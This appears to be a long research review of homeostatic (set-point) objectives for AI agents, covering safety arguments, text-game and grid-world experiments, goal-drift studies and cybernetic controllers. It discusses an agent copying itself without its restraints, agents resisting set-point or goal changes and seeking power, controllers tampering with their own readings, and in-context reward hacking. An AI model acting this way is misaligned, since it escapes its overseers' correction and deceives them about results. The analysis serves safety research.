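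Other needs can stop this process. If each lock uses resources that the agent's other variables need, and this adds a penalty of 20, the agent gets two locks but not a third. Pihlakas replied along these lines that putting too many resources into one means to an end is uneconomical. This is a good answer as long as the penalty for using those resources falls on the agent itself.

He also replied that someone will probably collect the paperclips, so the number in the bin need not stay at 100. This is a better answer because it gives the agent a job it can finish instead of a state it must preserve forever. But such a job departs from homeostasis, since a body never finishes regulating its temperature.

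An agent that can predict deviations may act even when all its variables are on target. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. At first their temperature dropped markedly, but over eight days the drop shrank. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to counter a deviation before it happened. In a simulation, an agent rewarded for reducing drive learned to do the same. A capable AI agent could likewise act to prevent a deviation it expects, including one that people are about to cause.

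### A successor without restraint

The same commenter gave the paperclip agent a second trait, "laziness", so that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because the effort outweighs the small gain in certainty. But it might rent a server, copy its program and delete the laziness from the copy, which would then work tirelessly on the fortress. The commenter compared this to a person who can't concentrate and takes a stimulant to hold down a job.

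Suppose the fortress would remove the whole theft risk, a benefit worth 100 units, but takes 1,000 units of effort to build. The lazy agent won't build it. But if making a copy to build it takes one unit, and the copy's effort doesn't count, the agent gains 99. The commenter thought that giving the agent a variety of needs would not help, since it could meet its other needs while the copy built the fortress.

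Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and gave several replies:

- Homeostasis is a necessary property of a safe agent, not a sufficient one. This is reasonable, but it concedes that homeostatic goals don't make an agent safe by themselves.
- The main agent will be held accountable for whatever its copy does. That affects the agent's choice only if its objective gives weight to being held accountable.
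- A properly built copy would also have balanced goals. This assumes what is in dispute, because the first agent gains by building an unbalanced one.
- The copy is not free, since its work may disturb other variables that the main agent is regulating.

The last reply is the strongest, and it suggests that designers should penalise the state of the world rather than the agent's own effort. An agent penalised for its own effort has a reason to delegate, for instance to a copy of itself. A set point for total electricity use avoids this problem because it counts the copy's consumption as well as the original's. The rule still leaves out any harm that no variable measures.

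Deleting the restraint may also be harder than the objection suggests. A trained neural network has no separate block of code for laziness, so the agent might have to retrain its copy, which could give the copy different goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) questions the standard assumption that an AI would improve itself whenever it could because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But some restraints are outside the network, such as written instructions or a spending limit, and those would be easy to leave out of a copy. Another commenter supported homeostatic design for agents of roughly human ability that can't copy themselves in large numbers, a restriction that would have to come from outside the objective.

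### Bounded stakes

The third claim is that set points limit how much an agent can gain from a risky plan. If an agent's total penalty is 2, no plan can gain it more than 2. A plan with a 1% chance of causing a penalty of 1,000 has an expected penalty of 10 from that risk, so the agent rejects it. An agent that values every extra paperclip equally has no such limit and might accept the risk for a large enough factory. The limit follows directly from the formula and is the clearest advantage of the homeostatic objective.

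But the reward has a maximum and no minimum. If an accident or an attacker pushes a variable 1,000 units off target, the agent can gain a million units of reward by correcting it, which may justify drastic action. The stakes are low near the target and rise as the variable moves away from it. A designer could cap the penalty, but further harm beyond the cap would not reduce the agent's reward.

Pihlakas and Three Laws see a version of this problem in safety rules. An AI with an extremely strong safety constraint might use enormous resources to check that it had never harmed anyone, so they want the value of further checking to diminish as well. They also admit that many practical goals will remain open-ended. An agent with even one open-ended goal may never be idle, however many set points it has.

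Animals seem to avoid extremes they have never experienced, and Keramati and Gutkin offer an explanation. They simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point, did not know which states were dangerous, and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the set point, because each step outward brought a punishment that made another step outward less likely. An AI agent that can delete a database with one command does not get a series of smaller punishments first.

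### Changing the set points

The fourth claim is that people can interrupt or redirect a homeostatic agent more easily. Pihlakas and Three Laws reason that such an agent is designed to assume that its set points may change, so it has little use for long-range plans. Once its needs are met, it has no strong reason to resist new ones. To discourage manipulation, they would also give the agent goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators.

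A household thermostat doesn't resist when someone turns its dial, but only because it has no information about dials. An agent with a good world model that regulates a room at 20°C might predict that its owner will change the set point to 25°C. If it scores that future by its present set point, the change brings a squared-error penalty of 25 at every step, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. If it scores the future by whatever set point then applies, it has no such reason, but it may gain by persuading the owner to choose a target that is easy to reach. Pihlakas and Three Laws want an agent that neither resists changes nor induces them, and they say the details still need working out. Easy interruption is therefore an extra requirement that set points alone do not meet.

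*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Earlier work had shown that most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open, a formal version of instrumental convergence. Turner and Tadepalli proved that this result doesn't require agents to be optimal.

Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Pac-Man dies at once if he meets a ghost, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A maximiser avoids the ghost in four of the six. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the endings worth 10 and 5. It always avoids the ghost in two of the six cases and has an even chance of avoiding it in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

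A decision rule is retargetable if rearranging the values assigned to outcomes can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Roughly, if staying alive gives access to n times as many similar outcomes as dying, then at least n times as many arrangements of those values favour staying alive as favour dying. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximisers, satisficers, agents that minimise their score, and quantilisers that draw from all outcomes equally. Their proof does not cover quantilisers that draw from human behaviour.

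A homeostatic agent chooses by expected score, so the result applies to it too. Suppose the room will settle at 18°C if the agent is switched off tonight, but the agent can bring it to 19, 20 or 21°C if it stays on. The agent then scores higher by staying on for three of the four possible set points.

The theorem counts goals and can't be used to tell which one an agent has. Designers don't choose goals at random, and they could pick a set point of 18°C or make a successful shutdown one of the targets. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking AI. They also note that a rule which always makes the same choice is not retargetable, though such a rule is rarely useful. Homeostatic agents can't easily avoid being retargetable, because people are supposed to be able to correct them by changing their set points.

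All of this assumes that the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote down. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward function shapes a network during training but need not become the network's goal. An agent trained on squared penalties may therefore not be homeostatic. In Pihlakas's own tests, language models told to hold a target sometimes drifted into maximising. One commenter on his post suggested training a model on five quite different tasks at once, so that it has to divide its time among them, hoping it would learn to move on once it had done one task thoroughly. An experimenter could test this by comparing the model with one trained on the same tasks one at a time.

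## Experiments with homeostatic agents and tasks

Experiments so far have mostly tested whether AI agents can hold variables near set points, not whether doing so makes them safer. Small language models could usually hold one variable but sometimes lost control when they had to hold two. Agents trained with standard algorithms in a grid world mostly failed. Simulated agents that could look after themselves did not help a partner unless the partner's needs counted as their own.

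### Two levels in a text game

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text games. Each model played each game for ten episodes of 100 steps. At each step, the model read the current numbers, replied with an amount to eat or harvest, and received its rewards as text.

- In the simplest game, the model keeps one level in a simulated body near a target while random changes push it up and down.
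- Another game has two such levels, which don't affect each other. Each has a target of 100.
- In a harvesting game, the model divides up to ten units per step between two resources with diminishing returns, so an even split is best.
- In a sustainability game, potatoes regrow faster when more remain, up to a limit, and the model should keep its harvest steady.

In the game with two levels, the model receives a separate reward for each. Small deviations from the target carry no penalty, but larger ones in either direction reduce the reward. Food is unlimited, but the model can't eat a negative amount, so it must wait for random changes to bring a high level down. A one-line program would play well by eating the shortfall when a level is below target and otherwise eating nothing.

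Both models mostly succeeded with one level, but with two levels both sometimes pushed one far above its target or left a drifting level uncorrected. In the worst published run, GPT-4o mini finished with level B 10,978 units above its target of 100. The table shows some of the steps and how far each level was from its target after each step.

| Step | Units eaten for A and B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
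|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0, 5 | −2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0, 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 30 | 3, 0 | 4 | 301 |
| 31 | 0, 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0, 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 45 | 0, 80 | −2 | 955 |
| 46 | 5, 0 | 5 | 948 |
| 47 | 0, 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6, 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

At step 7 both levels were slightly high or about to be, and the model sensibly consumed nothing. At step 8 both were still high, but it consumed 5 units for B. At step 10 it consumed another 10, although B was already 10 units too high. From step 31 the amount it consumed for B grew by 5 at a time, from 15 to 325.

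By step 30 the mistake was already hard to undo. Random changes in the published runs never lower a level by more than 7 units, so B would have needed at least 43 steps to return to its target even if the model had stopped adding to it.

### Maximising or copying

Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that "the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers". The final number fits that description, but the individual steps fit it less well. When A fell below its target, the model fed A roughly what it lacked and gave B nothing, and it was still doing this at step 100. An agent trying to maximise B would not have paused feeding B, and with unlimited food it could have eaten a million units at once.

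Another explanation is that the model was copying itself. A language model continues the text in front of it, and as the game goes on, more and more of that text consists of the model's own earlier replies. Several other published runs of GPT-4o mini contain number patterns that fit copying better than maximising:

- In a run that ended with B 227 units too high, the model ate less and less for B near the end: 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3.
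- In the harvesting game, it split its ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10. It was still choosing 0–10 at step 100, even though the prompt for this run had told it that balance pays.
- In the sustainability game, it repeated the harvests 2, 3, 4 even after the stock had reached its limit of 20. It could have taken more, so here the pattern made it take too little.

A later abstract of *BioBlue* gives copying as the main hypothesis, but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. Copying also occurs outside those games, since the 2, 3, 4 cycle comes from a game with one resource. One clue is that in the worst run, the model fed exactly one level at every published step from the eighth on, as if it were not allowed to do nothing. An experimenter could test this by giving "wait" its own named action. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas,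 2025) includes a positive label for doing nothing among many changes to try.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that developers train models on weighted sums of several rewards, which can favour putting everything into one objective. This could explain the results in the harvesting game, where the two resources compete for ten units, but not those in the game with two levels, where an agent maximising a weighted sum would eat enormous amounts for both. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) studies a related training problem, in which a combined reward improves some objectives while others get worse. This makes the suspicion more plausible but doesn't show that such training causes a model to neglect a number in a game.

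The evidence from these games is also limited in other ways. The project began at a hackathon in early 2025, according to *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta. Pihlakas and Kuriakose labelled the failures by hand and gave no overall failure rates, though they released the raw logs. In the comments on the write-up, Pihlakas argues that averages would hide the failures, because they start at different steps and affect different levels. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but one could still count how many of the ten runs failed.

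Both models were also small and dated from 2024. Models from 2025 and 2026 may not fail this way, or may take longer to fail, but these runs can't show which.

An agent that copies its earlier replies may harm the people relying on it as much as one that maximises. A patient whose insulin dose rises by 5 units at a time is in danger whatever the cause. But if the model is copying, hiding its earlier replies should help, while a real drive to maximise would probably require different training.

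Another option is to take the control rule out of the language model. *Gubernaut* (2026) does this for a different problem, keeping an agent calm when users provoke or flatter it. Its controller is ordinary code that never reads text, so it has no replies to imitate. However, a language model still supplies the controller's readings, which may be wrong.

### Trained agents in a grid world

Agents that learn by trial and error offer a more direct test of homeostatic rewards, because the experimenter chooses what they learn from. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of small grid worlds with 5 × 5 usable squares. In the homeostasis tasks, an agent gains points for food but loses points when it has too little or too much food in its body. A version with two needs scores drink in the same way.

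Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and three network designs for each. Every agent trained for about a million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps, and Pihlakas repeated the process 100 times. Handwritten rules and random actions provided approximate upper and lower bounds for the agents' scores. GPT-4o mini also played, but only once per task because of cost. The table shows results from grids whose layout changes between episodes.

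| Task | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food near a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink near set points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one food tile | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents were almost perfect at collecting food but no better than chance at regulating it. When the layout stayed the same, the best score for regulating food improved only to −72.91. GPT-4o mini did badly on the grid even with one need, although it had mostly managed one level in the text game. Having to move around may explain the difference, but a single trial isn't enough to tell.

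Several agents scored exactly −92.75 with one need and twice that, −185.50, with two. They may all have settled into the same extreme behaviour, such as eating without a break.

These results show that a homeostatic reward is not enough to produce a homeostatic agent, but other experiments show that trained agents can regulate themselves. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do so, and *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) trained agents to manage several internal levels at once. In that paper's environment, an agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful would run short of the others. Dividing the agent into modules helped, as the title indicates. The failures in Pihlakas's grid may therefore come from the algorithms, the amount of training or the details of the task.

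They also leave the safety question open, because the safety of an objective can't be tested with an agent that never learned it. Pihlakas proposed a project on interrupting homeostatic agents in 2018, according to *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, but tests of interruption and side effects are still only planned in the November 2025 version of the grid world paper. Another planned test would let an agent create either balanced helpers or runaway optimisers. This is relevant to the objection that a restrained agent might build an unrestrained successor, though the helpers would follow fixed programs and the agent would not design them itself.

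### Feeding a partner

The food-sharing task gives an agent points for letting another agent eat, so it can't show whether homeostasis alone leads to sharing. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) removed that bonus. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

One agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. At each step, the agent with the food either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food to its partner, which makes the partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

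Drive, the agent's distance from a good state, is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent, with 20 training runs for each:

- an agent that regulates only its own energy
- an agent that also sees its partner's energy
- an agent that doesn't see its partner's energy, but adds half of the partner's drive to its own
- an agent that both sees its partner's energy and adds half of the partner's drive

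Agents learned to keep both themselves and their partner alive only when their own drive included their partner's drive. Those that could also see their partner's energy level passed food more selectively, giving it when the partner's energy was low. Agents that could see their partner's energy level but did not share its drive did no better than agents that could not see it.

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the agent passes food instead of eating, it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29. A selfish agent gains nothing in return, but an agent that shares half of its partner's drive gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, so it passes the food.

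The first simulation is a slightly unfair test of homeostasis, because energy can't be too high, so the agent never has a reason to stop eating. A second simulation penalised excess energy. The agent had to carry food along a row of five squares, and each meal replaced the energy that one agent used in about 33 steps. Feeding itself and its partner would have taken about 12 of those steps, so the selfish agent had plenty of time to help, but it let its partner starve.

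Yoshida and Man also let both agents move around a field, where either could have an accident and need food from the other. Selfish agents again did not learn to help, although they might later need help themselves.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that an agent with limited needs will be kind once it has met them. Such an agent may leave spare food alone, but it has no reason to give it to anyone. Adding a partner's welfare to the objective would make the agent help, but this remedy depends little on homeostasis, since it would make a reward maximiser help too. Designers would still have to decide whose welfare to include and how much it should count.

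A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), hid the partner's energy from the agent. The agent saw only its partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's energy. The agent's own energy produced expressions in the same way, so the agent could train a decoder on its own expressions and energy, then apply it to its partner's expressions. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of five squares, with 95% confidence intervals.

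| What the agent uses | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Adds half of the partner's decoded drive | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Does both | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, which is close to the figures in the top row. Yoshida and Man had not expected untrained decoders to help at all, and they did not explain the result. Some random decoders may happen to give a higher drive when the partner is hungry, which would fit the wide intervals.

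The decoder worked partly because both agents expressed their energy in the same way. An AI system does not have a body like a person's, so it could not learn to read people by studying itself. Decoded distress is also only a proxy for actual need. In the simulation, the agent could improve its partner's expression only by feeding the partner, but a more capable agent might find it easier to stop someone from complaining.

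### Tests that could decide

Two separate questions remain: why language models run away in the text game, and whether set-point rewards make trained agents safer.

For the text game, Pihlakas's 2025 plan includes showing the model only the latest numbers, which are enough to choose the right action. An experimenter could take the numbers from step 30 of the worst run, where B was 301 units too high, and give them to a new instance of the model. If the new instance feeds B nothing, the history probably caused the overfeeding. If it also feeds B, copying earlier replies can't be the reason, though Pihlakas notes that the model might guess from the extreme number that a runaway is under way and continue it.

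The plan also includes inserting runaway histories into the conversation. Adding the opposite kind, in which earlier replies add less and less to a level while it falls below target, would help distinguish copying from a drive to maximise. A model that copies should continue both patterns, whereas a model with a drive to maximise should continue only the upward one. Pihlakas also proposed a "Runaway Index" that would automatically score failures by how often and how early they occur, which would supply the missing failure rates.

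Testing the safety claim requires agents that differ only in their rewards. An experimenter could train copies of one network in the same world, some with a linear reward, some with a reward that has diminishing returns, and some with a reward that peaks at a set point. If diminishing returns made agents as safe as a set point did, homeostasis would add little.

The formulas predict different reactions to interruption. Suppose an interruption makes the agent miss its next unit of food. The table gives the reward the agent would lose under 3 × food, 3 ln(food), and a squared penalty around a set point of 5. A negative number means the agent is better off without the food.

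| Units the agent already has | Linear | Diminishing returns | Set point of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.08 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.55 | −1 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.15 | −31 |

If agents could give up resources to block an interruption, the linear agent should give up the same amount at any resource level. The agent with diminishing returns should give up less as its level rises, but always something. The set-point agent should give up the most when it is far below its set point and nothing when it has enough. A test that interrupts only satisfied agents would therefore make homeostatic agents seem more willing to be interrupted than they are. The experimenter should also include long interruptions, because a satisfied agent that can predict that its levels will drain during one has a reason to resist.

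An agent that stops early will probably cause fewer side effects simply because it does less, so experimenters should compare agents after they have produced the same amount of useful work. They should also include a linear agent that a timer switches off at that point. If the timer limits side effects as well as the set point does, the advantage comes from stopping and not from homeostasis.

Suitable test worlds already exist. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* generates varied environments for measuring the damage that trained agents do while pursuing a goal. For language models, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a farm where agents direct two tractors to harvest corn and can give up some of it to avoid killing animals in the field. An experimenter could fine-tune copies of one model on other tasks, each copy with a different one of the three rewards, and compare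 how much corn they give up per animal. None of the rewards should include the animals, because the experiment would then repeat Yoshida and Man's finding that agents look after what their objective includes.

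## Ultrastability and goal drift in long-running AI agents

In 1948 Ashby built a machine that changed its method when the method failed, and he called systems of this kind ultrastable. The language model that kept overfeeding one level in the text game never did this, even though its method was clearly failing. Some researchers now want to use ultrastability to keep AI agents on task for thousands of steps. But an ultrastable system keeps any change that brings its readings back into range, even one that only corrupts the readings.

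### The homeostat

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine that Ashby named the homeostat. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet on top, and the variable to control is the magnet's angle from its central position. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to this angle, which turns their magnets. A unit's settings determine how strongly each incoming current acts and in which direction. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push, but with others, each movement amplifies the next and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

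Each unit has a rotary switch with 25 positions, whose settings Ashby took from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings beyond about 45°, its unit's switch moves to the next position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The four switches together offer 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that each correction pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the magnet returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, three switch positions failed before the fourth worked.

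The homeostat has two feedback loops. In the fast loop, currents between the magnets correct small disturbances. In the slow loop, limits and switches change how the fast loop responds. An ordinary autopilot connected backwards to the ailerons will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable one would make the roll worse only until the roll passed a limit, and would then try other connections until one levelled the plane.

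The designer therefore doesn't need to know the right connections, but the search takes time. If a fraction p of the settings is stable and each trial is like a random draw, the search takes 1/p trials on average. At 2.5 seconds per trial, that is ten seconds if one setting in four works, and 29 days if one in a million does. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes a later version with a memory of past successes, which reached stability sooner. The original had no such memory, so if it adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start again when the first returned.

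The limits that trigger the slow loop must also lie well inside the lethal ones. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and why it counts as essential if it can. Ashby's answer was that the switch must move before the variable reaches the point of no return. This works only if the variable approaches that point gradually. Ashby admitted that the homeostat would not avoid a sudden "lethal" change, because nothing would go out of range beforehand.

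### Six laws for AI agents

In their "Agent Cybernetics" framework, Wang and colleagues pair six cybernetic ideas with six design principles for agents. They ran no experiments. The table gives an example of each recommendation and the related practice they mention.

| Cybernetic idea | Recommendation | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Diagnose a failed test before editing the code again | Software that returns tool results to the model and makes it respond |
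| Requisite variety | Match the agent's tools and memory to the variety of the task | Majority voting and debates between models |
| Homeostasis | Restate the goal regularly and revise it if failures persist | Some restating, hardly any revising |
| Black box | Test an unfamiliar system with harmless commands first | Exploration in reinforcement learning |
| Second-order regulation | Detect when the agent is repeating itself | Human approval of risky actions, but few monitors for repetition |
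| Channel capacity | Compress the history and keep what helps the next decision | Memory banks, retrieval and libraries of skills |

Engineers had therefore found much of this without the theory. Wang and colleagues accept that, but reply that cybernetics explains why the practices work and shows what is missing. They would first add a monitor that detects repeated actions, such as an endless cycle of editing code and failing the same test. It would be easy to build and probably useful, but engineers don't need cybernetics to notice that an agent is repeating itself.

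Wang and colleagues give a more ambitious account of goal drift, an agent's tendency to stray from its original objective. They argue that tool outputs, error messages and old plans build up in the agent's context (the text the model reads before each action) and dilute the original instructions, so the agent turns to whatever makes sense locally. A coding agent might get the current test to pass but break an interface it was supposed to preserve. A research agent studying the theoretical limits of language models might end up comparing benchmarks for prompts after a series of steps that each seemed reasonable.

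They recommend two loops. In the fast loop, software adds the original specification to the context every 20 to 50 steps, along with a list of what is done, pending and broken. They don't derive that interval from any theory. If the same requirements stay broken over several checks, the slow loop reformulates the goal, divides it into new subgoals or refers the problem to a person.

The slow loop in Ashby's homeostat changes the connections but not the 45° limit, whereas Wang and colleagues describe ultrastability as revising the acceptable region itself. This difference matters for safety because an autopilot that could revise its acceptable region might count a 60° roll as level instead of leveling the plane. Wang and colleagues require evidence and explicit confirmation before a research agent adopts a new question. For coding agents, asking a person is only one of the options, so an agent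 could drop a requirement because it is hard to meet.

### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues had measured drift a year earlier in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles that put pressure on them to pursue the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score compares each agent's behaviour with and without this pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its original goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2.

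When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends the same kind of strong prompt, along with explicit goal reminders, so the homeostatic remedy was partly in use under another name.

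In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Even with strong prompts, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer profit phases led to more drift. Agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with gibberish. Agents drifted more when the context contained more gibberish. This suggests that agents copy their earlier behaviour, which is also the leading explanation for the runaway feeding in the text game. But most of the supporting correlations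 were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

These results count against the simplest version of the dilution account but don't refute it, because real error messages may be harder to ignore than a repeated token. If copying is the main cause, a reminder leaves all the bad examples in the context, whereas compressing the history, which Wang and colleagues recommend for a different reason, would remove them.

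Newer models resist pressure much better but can still inherit drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the share-trading test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and asked them to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest test with a change of goal.

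In that test, most of the other models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old shares. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes a distinction that may apply here, between "commitment drift", where the goal is missing from the later context, and "binding drift", where the goal is present but the model fails to connect it with the things it concerns. A reminder should help when the goal is missing, but may do little for an agent that can already state the goal and doesn't apply it to the shares it holds.

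Inherited drift also depends on the task. When the agents had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most recovered from the bad history, possibly because the choices were simpler.

An experimenter could test whether dilution or copying better explains the drift by repeating the handover in three ways: with a reminder of the goal, with the weaker agent's replies deleted but its portfolio unchanged, and with both. If the reminder reduces drift as much as deleting the replies does, dilution is the better explanation. If only deletion reduces drift, the model was probably copying the replies.

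### Resisting drift without resisting correction

Menon and colleagues warn that an agent which never drifts may also be hard to correct. They tested one part of this by rewriting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to give the agent a new goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. GPT-5.1 both resisted drift and accepted an authorised change, so one model can do both, at least in a game with two clear goals.

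In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose holding a model's persistence at a set point. A probe would measure persistence from the model's internal activity, and a controller would adjust that activity until the measurement matched the set point. They have not tested the idea.

Another approach uses a separate supervisor. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains an external agent to steer other agents back to their overall goal when they drift, without changing their weights. Such a supervisor must be told about authorised changes, or it will treat them as drift and undo them.

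### Gubernaut

*Gubernaut* puts a simple controller around a language model to keep it calm under attack. A small model rates the intensity of each user message, I, from 0 to 1, and its valence, v, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The controller then updates a number called arousal:

arousal ← arousal + g × I × max(0, −v) − d

The result always stays within a fixed range. The gain g and decay d are constants that the developer, Dushyant Sharma, has not published. If they were 0.5 and 0.1, an insult with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.75 would raise arousal by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Three such insults would bring arousal to 0.6, and three apologies would lower it to 0.3. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the model to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility, and where possible makes its replies less random.

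Sharma tested the controller on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model then rated the replies of all four, including its own, from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), which gave 16 pairs of writer and judge. The controlled replies to single messages were rated calmer in 15 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had decided in advance that the controller had to do better in all 16 pairs to pass, so it failed the test.

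| Writer | Average reduction in reactivity | Judges with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

GPT-5.5 was already calm, so the controller had little to improve.

The 16 results come from four sets of replies, each scored four times, so they are not 16 independent tests. A fourth judge can show that the first three were not unusual, but adds no new behaviour to judge. No people rated the replies, so models may all score highly a flat tone that users would find cold. Sharma published the replies so that others can score them again, but withheld the judges' scoring guide and the test messages.

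The comparison is a bigger problem because the uncontrolled models had a plain assistant prompt and no group had a fixed instruction to stay calm. In an early practice run, a bug stopped the valence ratings from reaching the controller, so hostility never raised arousal, yet the controlled replies still passed. Sharma attributes this to the system's calm default instructions, its description of itself and its lower randomness. These factors may also explain some of the main result. His next priority is a test with a fixed instruction.

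He considers recovery the clearest evidence for a closed loop, because arousal fell after the attacker apologised in tests of all four models. But the formula guarantees this fall once the ratings are no longer hostile. The ratings also describe only the user's messages, which followed a fixed script, so a calm reply from the agent could not make the next message friendlier. In these tests the controller mostly reacted directly to disturbances, like the cow that warms its blood when its skin senses cold, and did not correct errors in its own output.

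*Gubernaut* is not ultrastable either, because its rules stay the same however badly they work. An early version measured only intensity, so it treated emotional apologies as further attacks, and arousal rose when it should have fallen. Sharma, acting as the slow loop, noticed this and added valence.

### Settling on a false reading

The homeostat's slow loop stops searching once the variable stays in range, whatever the reason. Suppose a room controller picks at random from 100 settings until the thermometer reading stays in range. Two settings heat the room properly, eight heat only the thermometer, and the other 90 fail. The search ends at one of the ten settings that keep the reading in range, so it has an 80% chance of leaving the room cold.

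The problem gets worse over time. If the controller is heating the room, a cold snap may push the reading out of range and restart the search. If it is heating the thermometer, the reading stays in range and the search doesn't restart. After one restart, the chance that the controller is still heating the room is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The selection rule has this effect whenever tampering is an option. The homeostat couldn't tamper, because its switches could change the connections between magnets but not the relay that detected a large deviation. An AI agent with access to files often has more ways to interfere with its own measurements.

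Language models can conduct this kind of search without retraining, a problem Pan and colleagues described in 2024 in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that the model's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour adapts through its context and the feedback it receives. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes its social media posts increasingly toxic to attract more engagement. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) says the same thing can happen when one model both writes and judges, since it may learn to earn higher scores from itself without improving the work.

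Later, *COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks with faulty tests and let them change their code but not the tests. Even the latest models still showed "a considerable number" of in-context reward hacks. This is a milder failure than tampering, because a model that trusts a wrong test may be misled rather than cheating.

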